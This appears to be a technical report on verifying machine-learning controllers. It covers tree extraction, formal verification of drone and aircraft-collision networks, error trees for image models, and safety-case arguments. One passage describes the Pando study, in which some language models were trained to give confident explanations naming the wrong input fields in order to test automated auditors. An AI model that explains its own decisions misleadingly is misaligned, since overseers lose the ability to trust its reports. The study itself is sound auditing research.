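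Fidelity also depended on the design of the networks. Networks that exchanged continuous signals instead of a fixed set of messages did about as well at the task, but their trees reached only 84.7% and 86.3% fidelity. Developers who plan to extract a tree can therefore design the original model to make extraction easier.

PRISM could not analyse five drones together because they have too many possible states. A collision involves only two drones, so Farooq and Iqbal calculated its probability for each of the 10 pairs and added the results. The sum can't be lower than the probability of at least one collision, provided the figures for the pairs are correct. They modelled the other three drones in each calculation as a random process fitted to 1,000 simulated episodes. They also made each drone in the model occasionally depart from its tree's decision, to allow for disagreement between the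 tree and the network. PRISM therefore analysed an approximation of the trees, which are approximations of the networks.

The analysis took 52 minutes for five drones. The model met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five on safety. It failed to capture all the targets often enough, and the drones did not specialise in different roles as often as the team had required. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes to test whether the results carried over:

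| Property | Requirement | Tree | Network | Difference (points) | Half-width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Leaving the area | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Keeping a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Capturing at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
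| Capturing all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.68 |

### What the drone figures support

Every difference in Farooq and Iqbal's table exceeds the half-width of its 95% interval, which contradicts their statement that the differences on safety are all within the intervals. The half-widths match what 10,000 independent episodes would give for the network's percentages. The difference for collisions is so close to its half-width that rounding could explain the excess. For full capture, it is more than four times the half-width, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

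The networks did better than the trees on all six properties. This is reassuring for these networks, but the method doesn't ensure that the tree will do worse than the network.

The networks' results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Farooq and Iqbal report a task success rate of 73.8% and describe success as capturing all the targets, but in their simulation the networks captured all the targets in only 48.2% of episodes.

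The random process that stands in for the other drones poses a more serious problem. With seven drones, the collision probabilities of the 21 pairs add up to 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each pair, or 1.68 points in total, and conclude that the result remains well below the 1% limit. But with that error the total could reach 2.09%, and the error alone exceeds the limit. With five drones, the total could reach 1.1% (0.3% plus 0.8 points), which is also over the limit.

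The 0.08 figure comes from a test in which halving the fitting data changed the collision result by that amount. If this was the change for the whole team, multiplying it by the number of pairs exaggerates the error. However, one test can't establish a worst case, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim to have a provably cautious bound. They have not yet used 99% confidence intervals for the fitted probabilities, but they estimate that doing so would raise the five-drone collision figure to about 0.8%, which would still meet the requirement.

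### How disagreements add up over an episode

A general argument connects a tree's fidelity to the safety of the original policy. Imagine that the tree and the network each control the system from the same starting state, with the same chance events. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states, so their outcomes can differ only in episodes with at least one disagreement. The probability of at least one disagreement is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at each step. For an episode of H steps, this gives:

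P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H × ε

Farooq and Iqbal state this bound without proof and do not specify which states to measure ε on. The argument requires ε to be the average disagreement rate over the states that occur during episodes. The engineer can use either the network's episodes or the tree's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. A rate measured on random inputs from the whole input space, or only on difficult states, is not valid here.

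For the drones, H is 200 and ε is 0.021, so the added risk is at most 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1. The bound should be even higher, at 5 × 200 × 0.021, or 21, because each of the five drones has its own tree and a disagreement by any of them can change the episode.

Better mathematics would not make the tree and the network follow the same path. If their disagreements were independent, about 98.6% of episodes would contain at least one, even for a single drone. The two have similar collision rates because most disagreements do not lead to a collision. Only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. If the engineer counted only these, the added risk for one drone would still be 200 × 0.021 × 0.07, or 29 percentage points. Leaving out the others would also be invalid, because a disagreement in open space can lead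 the drone into danger later.

To keep the added risk for a single drone below 0.5 percentage points, ε must be at most 0.005/200, or 0.000025. By the 3/n rule, the engineer would need about 120,000 independent cases without a disagreement to show this. Successive states in an episode aren't independent, so it is safer to count whole episodes. If the tree and the network agree throughout 600 independent episodes, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of episodes contain a disagreement. The same 600 episodes can cover all the drones at once. At the reported fidelity, however, almost every episode would contain at least one disagreement.

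### What the tree adds to direct testing

An engineer who can run 600 episodes to compare the tree with the network can also test the network directly. By the same rule, 300 independent episodes without a collision would show that its collision rate is at most 1%. In Farooq and Iqbal's 10,000 episodes, the rate was 0.2%, with an interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. This is good evidence that the networks meet the limit in the simulator when the drones start from random positions, and the PRISM analysis adds almost nothing to it. Neither result covers other starting conditions, such as drones that begin close together.

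The same is true of a single decision, for which H is 1. Suppose the engineer has proved that a tree always obeys the 2-second rule, and finds that it agrees with the braking model on all of 3,000 random inputs. The engineer can then be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule on at most 0.1% of inputs. But the engineer could have reached the same limit without a tree, by checking the model's outputs on those 3,000 inputs against the rule and finding no violations.

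The tree offers little advantage for failures that are too rare to simulate. PRISM can calculate a probability of one in a billion for the tree, but the bound for the network also includes H × ε, which no realistic number of queries can make that small.

A counterexample from the tree is more useful than a proof, because the engineer can try it on the network. Analyzing a tree can reveal starting states that random simulation would almost never sample, such as the 12 in 100 million for cart-pole.

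### Verifying the network itself

An engineer who has the network's parameters can verify the network directly, without the tree. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method for networks with ReLU neurons. The program searches for an input that meets the conditions of a requirement but produces an output the requirement forbids. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved that the network meets the requirement.

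As in the exact conversion to a tree, the problem is linear once each neuron is known to be positive or zero, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex first solves the linear part, temporarily allowing some neurons to have outputs that don't match their inputs. It then corrects these neurons, and splits a neuron into its positive and zero cases only if repeated corrections fail. In the experiments, the average nesting depth of these splits was at most 69 for every requirement.

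The researchers tested it on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and recommends one of five actions, such as a strong left turn. The researchers checked ten requirements, some of which apply to only one network.

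Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, later trained tree ensembles on the outputs of these networks and checked the same requirements with VoTE. Together, the two studies allow a comparison between verified networks and verified imitations:

| Requirement | Networks | Tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 pass, 4 undecided | 45 pass |
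| 2 | 1 passes, 35 fail | 36 pass, 4 fail |
| 3 and 4 | 42 pass each | 42 pass each |
| 5 and 10 | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | Passes | Fails |
| 7 | Undecided | Fails |
| 8 | Fails | Passes |
| 9 | Passes | Fails |

Requirement 8 applies when the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The system must then either report no conflict or repeat the advice. The network violates this requirement, but its imitation satisfies it. An engineer who verified the imitation and applied the result to the network would have missed a fault that also appeared in simulations. For requirements 6 and 9, verifying the imitation would have raised false alarms.

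The ensembles' accuracy was above 95% on held-out data. However, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani wanted to replace the networks, so they removed from the data every example that broke a requirement. This may explain why the ensemble passed requirement 8, and makes the comparison an unfair test of extraction. The comparison still shows that a proof about the ensemble may not hold for the network, even when their agreement is high.

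Requirement 2 shows why a proven violation needs interpretation. Under this requirement, reporting no conflict must never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Engineers later decided that the 35 failures were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. Here, verification exposed a problem with the requirement, which is a matter for validation.

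Checking requirement 1 took Reluplex about 110 hours and still left four networks undecided. Newer tools are much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the network's outputs over a region of inputs, and divides the problem into smaller parts if the limits are too wide to show whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

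Rounding complicates the verification of networks as well as trees. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In previous competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking a requirement by no more than a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same requirement could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it breaks the original requirement without tolerance when the organisers run the network. The result can still depend on the software and hardware used, so an engineer should repeat borderline cases on the computer that will be in the car.

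Marzari and colleagues consider methods for checking single decisions the most mature. Methods that cover many steps scale poorly and have no standard benchmarks, so a drone team remains hard to verify directly too. Some tools can map the whole unsafe region, meaning all the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision. On a small aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this, while an approximate one found 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds.

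For the braking model, the extracted tree could help organise such checks. For each leaf marked "brake", the engineer can use a network verifier to check whether the network ever fails to brake in the part of the leaf's box where the 2-second rule requires it. If the verifier finishes, its result covers every input in that part. It would therefore find the fault between 20 and 25 metres that the tree's majority vote had hidden, however small the faulty region was.

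### Deploying the tree

If the network is unavailable or too large to verify, developers can use the tree to control the system instead. The proof then applies to the deployed model, and the tree's fidelity to the network matters only as far as it affects performance.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models in 2019. She argues that a completely faithful explanation of a black-box model would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, and argues that these are often as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features.

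The usual reply is that for some tasks, no readable model performs comparably. An explicit tree can also be too large for anyone to understand by reading it, as the drone trees are, with 1,800 nodes each. Size matters less for verification, because a program can check a tree that people cannot read.

Performance can be surprisingly good. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, extracted a tree from a neural network that operates a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network chooses between 219 actions, most of which reroute power by switching connections within a substation. The researchers collected its decisions in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and used them to train a tree with 100 leaves. They tested both on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks:

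| Controller | Average steps survived (maximum 6,048) | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural network | 3,884 | 37 |
| Extracted tree | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree did better than the network, although it chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and sometimes chose poor actions at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. A better-trained network might have beaten the tree.

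Permutation importance showed that the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. The tree therefore works better as a replacement for the network than as an explanation of it. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree might perform poorly if a familiar pattern of connections occurs under different electrical conditions.

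The average results also did not show a dangerous event in one episode that the tree completed, when it briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. The simulator permits short overloads, so this did not count as a failure. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not formally verify the tree and say it should not be treated as certified for safety. They recommend filters that block dangerous actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

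A tree can also be a poor substitute for a smooth controller, because its output jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) replaced a smooth network that balances a pole with a tree of depth 7. The tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes but rapidly switched the direction of the force, which could wear out a real motor. They say the results mathematically prove that the pole's movement is bounded, but 50 simulations cannot prove this. They also report swings of about 0.5 radians, which conflicts with their failure limit of 0.209.

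### Ensembles and their size limits

If a single tree performs too poorly, developers can deploy and verify an ensemble of trees instead. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, so the program has to check combinations of leaves. With B trees of depth d, there are up to 2^(dB) combinations, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ for 25 trees of depth 20. Many of these are impossible. For example, an input can't reach a leaf that requires a range below 30 metres in one tree and a leaf that requires a range above 50 metres in another.

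VoTE first makes a quick estimate of the limits on the ensemble's output by adding up each tree's lowest leaf value, and then each tree's highest. If these limits satisfy the requirement, the proof is complete. Otherwise, VoTE divides the inputs according to the leaves of one tree after another until it proves the requirement or finds a counterexample.

In their earlier study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani applied VoTE to ensembles that predict whether two vehicles will collide. The models had six features and 20 or 25 trees. The researchers checked whether the output stayed correct when each feature of a test case changed by up to 5% of its scale:

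| Random forest with 25 trees | Accuracy | Test cases that withstand every such change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 5 minutes |
| Depth 15 | 92.9% | 35.1% | 28 minutes |
| Depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |

The deepest forest was the most accurate but also the most sensitive to small changes in its input, and an accuracy test would not have shown that sensitivity. Some sensitivity is unavoidable, because every classifier has a boundary where a tiny change alters the output. Adding noisy examples to the training data raised the share of robust cases slightly, to 32.7% for the deepest forest. Checking the retrained forest took almost 15 hours, because the noisy data produced trees with more full-length branches.

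The number of features matters even more. On images of handwritten digits, with 784 features, VoTE could list every possible combination for up to four trees of depth 10. With five trees, it had not finished after 72 hours. VoTE could check larger ensembles only for narrower requirements, such as robustness to changes within a small square of pixels.

By contrast, the ACAS Xu ensembles had five features and 200 trees of depth 10, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked most of the requirements in about a second per model. The slowest, requirement 8, took about ten minutes. An ensemble for the braking model, with four features, would probably be as manageable. For a replacement for the Airbus network, with 22 features, the developers would have to test whether verification is manageable, and should do so before they commit to the design.

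## Models that take images or text

The digit images that VoTE could not handle had 784 features each, far fewer than a car's camera produces. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Both tools work best when a person can name every feature and judge how it should affect the model's output, which nobody can do for a pixel.

### Why pixels and words are poor features

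Suppose the car also has a camera and a neural network that reports whether a pedestrian is ahead. In a typical image, the pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels. If an engineer shuffles one of these pixels across the test images, the other 3,999 still show the pedestrian, and the output almost never changes. Every pixel scores close to zero, as the three redundant range sensors did, even though the network depends entirely on the image. Scoring the pixels is also slow, since shuffling each feature once on 1,000 images takes about 150 million model runs.

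A decision tree extracted from an image model would be unreadable. The same pixel may show tarmac in one image and a face in the next, so a reader cannot compare a test like "brightness of the pixel in row 112, column 87 is at most 131" with any requirement. Some raw inputs are easier to interpret. The VPN network took raw bytes, but packet headers have a standard layout, so the researchers could look up what byte 49 contained.

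Trees of single-pixel tests also grow very large, even for a far simpler model that reports whether most of the 25 pixels in a black-and-white patch are white. A network can compute this with one weighted sum, but an exact tree needs 10,400,600 leaves because it has to keep testing until it has found 13 pixels of the same colour.

Text causes a similar problem. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. The fifth word of a message has no fixed role, so instead of using each word position as a feature, the engineer might create one feature per word, set to 1 if the message contains it. However, "chest pain but no fever" and "no chest pain but fever" contain the same words, so a tree built on these features has to give both the same urgency, even if the model doesn't.

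Permutation importance and tree extraction can still suit a language model if its input is really a table. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees, each of which used one to four of ten named fields, such as a risk estimate. An engineer could shuffle these fields across cases or extract a tree that tests them. Asking the models for their reasons is no substitute, because the researchers trained a third of them to give confident explanations that named the wrong fields. The researchers allowed their automated auditors only ten queries per model, far fewer than an engineer would use to extract a tree.

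### Grouping pixels into regions

Shuffling whole regions between images produces scores well above zero, but it pastes part of one street into another, and the network may react to the unnatural result. The content of a region also varies, so the lower left quarter may contain a parked car in one image and a child in the next.

*LIMEtree* (2020) presents a method that divides each image into its own regions, hides different combinations of them and fits a tree to the network's outputs. The tree therefore explains one image, not the whole model. On 100 photographs, trees of unlimited depth had perfect fidelity because they could grow a separate leaf for every combination, up to 256 leaves for 8 regions and more than a million for 20.

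*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that uses image-editing software to change one aspect of a picture, then compares the classifier's confidence before and after. An engineer could use this approach to change a pedestrian's coat from light to dark. The edited image can look more natural than one with a swapped region, but the software may also alter the background, so someone has to compare each edited image with the original.

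### Soft decision trees

Each test in a tree can also use the whole image. In a soft decision tree, every node multiplies each pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. People can view the weights as a picture, called a filter. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained such trees to recognise handwritten digits:

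| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Soft tree of depth 8, trained on the correct answers | 94.45% |
| Soft tree of depth 8, trained on the correct answers and the network's outputs | 96.76% |
| Neural network | 99.21% |

Training on the network's outputs made the tree more accurate, but it still made about four times as many errors as the network. The tree and the network must disagree on at least 2.45% of the test images, the difference between their accuracies. Frosst and Hinton proposed the tree as a replacement for the network, so it did not need to be good evidence about the network. The tree is also hard to read as a whole because it has 255 filters of 784 weights each. Filters suit digits, which are centred in the image, better than pedestrians, who can appear anywhere.

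Soft trees of this kind are now mainly of historical interest for image models. The later neural-backed decision trees replace only the last layer of a network with a tree, so the layers that process the image remain unreadable. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses soft trees to plan bridge maintenance. After training, the method turns each soft test into a yes-or-no test on a weighted sum and prunes the tree.

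### Trees over named concepts

A tree is much easier to read if it tests for concepts such as "wheel" or "sky". Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, trained detectors for around 200 concepts on the internal activity of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They discarded detectors that were less than 75% accurate and trained a tree to predict the network's output from the rest. On a four-class task, a tree of depth 5 agreed with the network on 91.3% of images. It recognised cars as images with a wheel, and people as images with an eyebrow and no wheel.

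The detectors were less reliable than this agreement suggests. Their average accuracy was 84.4% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. If five tests on a path through the tree each had that accuracy and made independent errors, all five would be right only 43% of the time. A concept tree can therefore agree with the network while misdescribing the image. For example, a "wheel" detector may respond to something else that is common in pictures of cars.

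Detectors usually output a probability, which can carry information about more than the named concept. A score of 0.7 instead of 0.95 for "pedestrian present" might mainly reflect darkness. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this leakage and use trees to locate it. They train one tree on yes-or-no concepts, then test whether the probabilities can split any leaf further. If so, the new split relies on leaked information, and its position in the tree shows which cases are affected.

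The list of concepts may also be incomplete. *Cause and Effect* (2021) notes that low agreement between a concept tree and the network may mean that the network uses concepts missing from the list.

Recent systems can still fail when a concept detector is wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, use a tree of concepts to choose a robot's next action. In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the detector for "bread inside microwave" gave 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave instead of closing it. When the researchers corrected that one value, the tree chose the right action. An engineer can trace this mistake to a single detector, which is an advantage over an unreadable policy. With less reliable concept labels, the trees became larger and performed worse.

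Developers can have a language model answer a question at each node instead of training detectors. *ACT* (Grari, Arni et al., 2025) does this for text and reports accuracy at least as good as that of ordinary prompting. Results on images are poor so far. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury et al., 2026) compared question trees with direct classification on four datasets, using three models that can process images, and the trees did worse in all 12 comparisons. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 58% on traffic signs and from 92% to 35% on handwritten digits. One wrong answer excludes the correct class, and later questions cannot restore it. The models tested are old, and newer ones may answer the individual questions better.

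With concept trees, the hard part of verification is checking the detectors. A verifier can easily prove that a tree brakes whenever "pedestrian present" is true, but the car could still hit a pedestrian whom the detector misses.

### Trees that predict where the model is wrong

A more practical approach is to leave the pixels alone and train a tree on recorded attributes of each image, such as weather, lighting or, in medicine, patient group. The tree predicts whether the original model is right or wrong:

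1. Run the model on test cases with known correct answers and mark each output as right or wrong.
2. Attach the recorded attributes to each case.
3. Train a shallow tree to predict the mark from the attributes.
4. Find the leaves with high error rates, and measure those rates again on fresh cases.
5. Examine the failures in these leaves, then collect more training data, add a safeguard or restrict the operating domain.

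Suppose the engineer tests the pedestrian network on 10,000 images that each contain a pedestrian, and it misses 400 of them, or 4%:

| Light | Weather | Images | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | 6,000 | 120 | 2% |
| Day | Rain | 1,500 | 45 | 3% |
| Night | Dry | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Night | Rain | 500 | 135 | 27% |

CART splits on light first because this lowers the Gini impurity slightly more than splitting on weather. It then splits the night images by weather and isolates the 500 taken in rain, in which the network misses more than a quarter of the pedestrians. Neither attribute alone would have shown this, since the network misses 9.4% of pedestrians across all night images and 9% across all rainy ones.

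The engineer has to read each leaf's error rate rather than its label. The network is right on most images in all four leaves, so a majority vote labels every leaf "right" and the tree appears uninformative.

Precision and recall describe how useful a rule like "night and rain" is. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are errors, is 135/500, or 27%. Its recall, the share of all errors that it flags, is 135/400, or 34%. The broader rule "night" has a recall of 59% but a precision of only 9.4%. Precision means little unless it is compared with the overall error rate, which is 4% here.

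### Results on real models

In *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction*, Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) developed a version of this method that searches for rules directly instead of growing a tree, and tried it on models that Facebook's software engineers used. For one model, which helps to trace bugs to the code changes that caused them, the rules showed that long crash reports from iPhones were a major source of errors. The engineers added features to the model, which reduced the errors. This case shows that an easily recorded attribute, such as the length of a report, can reveal a weakness in a model that processes text. The data are internal to the company, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

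In *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (2025), Eberlein, Cito and Grunske replaced the rule search with trees. Their tool, MMDFast, first trains a random forest to predict the errors and keeps the three most important features. It then fits a tree with at most two tests on any route, turns the best branch into a rule, removes the cases that the rule covers, and repeats until the rules cover 60% of the errors. They tested it on random forests trained on 11 tables of data. These are three of the results:

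| Prediction task | Precision (older method, MMDFast) | Recall (older method, MMDFast) | Seconds (older method, MMDFast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between code changes in Python | 0.17, 0.34 | 0.48, 0.62 | 1,944, 1.6 |
| Heart failure | 0.47, 0.58 | 0.80, 0.65 | 54, 0.4 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.88, 0.85 | 237, 1.6 |

The F1 score improved significantly on 10 of the 11 tasks, and MMDFast was 51 to 1,638 times faster. On the heart failure data, one set of rules flagged patients who were early in their follow-up, were over 68, or had high serum creatinine, a sign of kidney problems. Eberlein and colleagues suggest that a clinician confirm the model's predictions for such patients. However, about half of the flagged predictions were correct, and each test used only about 60 patients.

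In this study's early experiments, features selected by permutation importance led to worse rules than features selected by Gini importance, despite the known biases of the Gini measure. All 11 datasets were tabular, so the results don't show how well permutation importance works on image models with recorded attributes.

### Failures that nobody recorded

A tree can only split on attributes in its data. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 images show wheelchair users, the network misses 40 of them (80%), and nobody recorded wheelchair use. If these images are spread evenly over the four conditions, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the error rate in each row, and the tree would show nothing unusual.

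An engineer can also mistake a recorded condition for an unrecorded cause that occurs with it. Suppose that 120 of the 500 rainy night images contain headlight glare from the wet road, and that the network misses the pedestrian in 108 of them but in only 27 of the other 380. An engineer who read the tree would conclude that rain causes the misses. Switching the system off in rain at night would then leave it active just after the rain stops, when the wet road can still produce glare.

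The engineer should therefore look at the missed images themselves and record any new attributes found there. For text classifiers, the network's internal activity is another source of attributes. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, break this activity down into features that respond to particular topics, such as sports statistics, and show which errors the classifier makes on texts that activate each feature. A person still has to decide what each feature represents.

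Building an error tree also requires the correct answer for each input, and generating another 100,000 labelled street scenes is harder than generating 100,000 combinations of range and speed.

### Which deployed models suit the tools

Permutation importance and extracted trees suit risk scores calculated from a table of patient data. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from neural networks with 9 to 34 tabular features, with F1 fidelity scores of 0.84 to nearly 1. Other tools that only query the model also work well on tables. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, where the models had 25 inputs, a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and a purpose-written script found all 24 flaws.

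The tools also suit monitors with a few dozen named sensor readings as inputs, such as temperatures and pressures, as long as the engineer accounts for correlations between sensors. They are best suited to controllers with a handful of inputs, such as the braking model or ACAS Xu, because a program can also thoroughly check the trees extracted from them.

Neither tool suits networks that process camera images, medical scans, speech or free text, because a single input, such as one pixel, has no fixed meaning. The same is true of raw signals, such as the 300th voltage reading in a heart trace. The tools become useful again if the model instead receives the heart rate and the intervals between beats, but someone must also verify the software that calculates these values.

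Many systems combine both types of model. A camera network may produce a list of objects with distances and speeds, which a second model uses to decide when to brake. The engineer can apply both tools to the second model and an error tree to the first. The engineer has to record the two analyses separately, because a tree extracted from the second model cannot reveal a pedestrian that the camera network failed to list.

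## What the results can support in a safety case

Before a car with the braking model goes on sale, someone has to decide whether the importance scores, extracted trees and query results are enough evidence that the model is safe. In many industries, developers prepare a safety case for this decision, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Importance scores and trees can only be part of the evidence. The developers still have to state their claims about the model and explain why the evidence supports them.

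### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to test. For the braking model, the broad claim might be that the car stops in time for obstacles ahead. This depends on at least three narrower claims: that braking when the time to collision is below 2 seconds is early enough, that the model always brakes below that threshold, and that the sensors and brakes work. The developers can divide the second claim again, for example into separate claims for dry roads, icy roads and driving with one faulty range sensor.

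*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, a circle refers to evidence, and a rhombus shows how a claim is divided into others. A diamond marks a part that still needs support, so an assessor can see where the argument is incomplete.

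Accurate evidence can still fail to support a claim. Suppose the developers cite an importance score of 0.001 as evidence that the model does not rely on the ice flag. The score may be correct, but as the earlier calculation showed, icy cases can be so rare that no model could score much higher. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim, or the argument for it, a defeater. If icy cases are that rare, their rarity is a defeater, because a model could rely on the flag and still have a low score.

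An argument that uses an extracted tree has more steps that can fail. The developers must show that the tree matches the original model, that the original model matches the software in the car, and that the sampled inputs match the operating domain. If a statistical result supports each step with 95% confidence, the confidence in all three together may be as low as 85%, because the 5% risks can add up.

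### Three claims about the braking model

The table shows what each tool can contribute to three claims that developers might want to make.

| Claim | Evidence from permutation importance | Evidence from the extracted tree | What would defeat the claim or its argument | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the intended inputs | Scores that match a ranking written down in advance, for single sensors and for groups | Tests on the expected features, with plausible thresholds, in repeated extractions | Correlated features, a hazard too rare to affect the score, or a tree that tests a substitute for the feature the model uses | Direct queries that change one input at a time, and simulated sensor faults |
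| No known shortcut remains | A low score for the suspect feature after the repair, on data where the feature varies | No branch that uses the shortcut in trees extracted after the repair | A replacement shortcut, or a shortcut spread over many features | Tests on new data in which the pattern does not hold, and knowledge of how the data arose |
| The requirement holds throughout the operating domain | None | Counterexamples to try on the model, and regions for a network verifier to check | One confirmed violation, or an operating domain wider than the region checked | Formal verification of the model itself, or enough random tests in each region |

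The second claim covers only known shortcuts, because finding no fault does not show that there is none. The developers can list the shortcuts they found and show that each one is gone. For the shortcut in which the ice flag suppressed braking, they would first check that the repaired model brakes on all 900 stored failures. They would also need to test it on fresh icy inputs, because a model trained on those 900 may have learned little else. The 3/n rule gives the number of fresh inputs they need.

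Permutation importance provides no evidence for the third claim, because a wrong threshold may not change the importance ranking. The extracted tree helps to find violations and divide up the checking, but a proof about the tree is direct evidence for this claim only if the tree itself controls the car.

### A safety argument for a ventilator model

Jia and colleagues built a partial safety argument for a model that advises intensive-care staff on when to take patients off a ventilator. Staff who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was therefore timely prediction of readiness. The model, a convolutional neural network, which combines neighbouring inputs, used 25 features to predict whether a patient would be ready in the next hour.

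The researchers used neither permutation importance nor an extracted tree, although they list tree extraction by Bastani and colleagues among the available methods. Their evidence came from three stages of development:

| Stage | Method | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the type of model | Comparison of six types of model | The network outperforms readable models |
| Training | Influential training cases | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement |
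| Verification and validation | Importance scores from DeepLIFT | The network relies on clinically valid factors |
| Verification and validation | Counterfactual examples | The network is robust |

To choose a model, Jia and colleagues compared candidates by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network reached 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree, so the researchers had a reason to accept an unreadable model. But the comparison depends on how well the developers built each alternative. An ordinary neural network scored 0.784 here, while McDermid and colleagues, whose team shares three members with Jia's, reported 0.93 to 0.94 for two networks on the same task. An assessor should therefore ask how much effort went into the readable models.

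The researchers had to decide whether to train on patients who needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours of its removal. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that the test patient still needed the ventilator. The researchers then estimated how each training case had influenced the other network's wrong prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube back, and the researchers left this group out of the training data.

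This is weak evidence, because three out of 15 is 20%, the share one would expect if such patients made up a fifth of the training data. A second plot supports the decision somewhat better, since it showed that more of the influential cases in this group did harm than good, but it concerns the same test patient. An assessor would also want to know how the chosen network performs on the kind of patient it never trained on, because the hospital will treat those patients too.

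DeepLIFT gives importance scores for individual patients, which the researchers averaged over the whole dataset. The five highest-ranked features were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Three of these correspond to entries in a weaning checklist from 2004, and clinicians also reviewed the ranking. Comparing the ranking with a checklist that predates the model is better than asking experts to explain a ranking they have just seen, but nobody had set an expected order in advance.

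Permutation importance could take DeepLIFT's place in this argument and would support the same limited claim.

A counterfactual example is a changed version of an input that produces a different output. For one 78-year-old patient, a program found three sets of changes that would reverse the prediction. The smallest set changed five features, which Jia and colleagues took as a sign of robustness for that patient, though they acknowledge that one patient is not enough to establish the claim. Finding a reversal that changes five features also does not rule out one that changes only two. The search gives an upper limit on how much change the network can withstand, but a claim of robustness needs a lower limit. A formal verifier can supply one by showing that no smaller change reverses the output.

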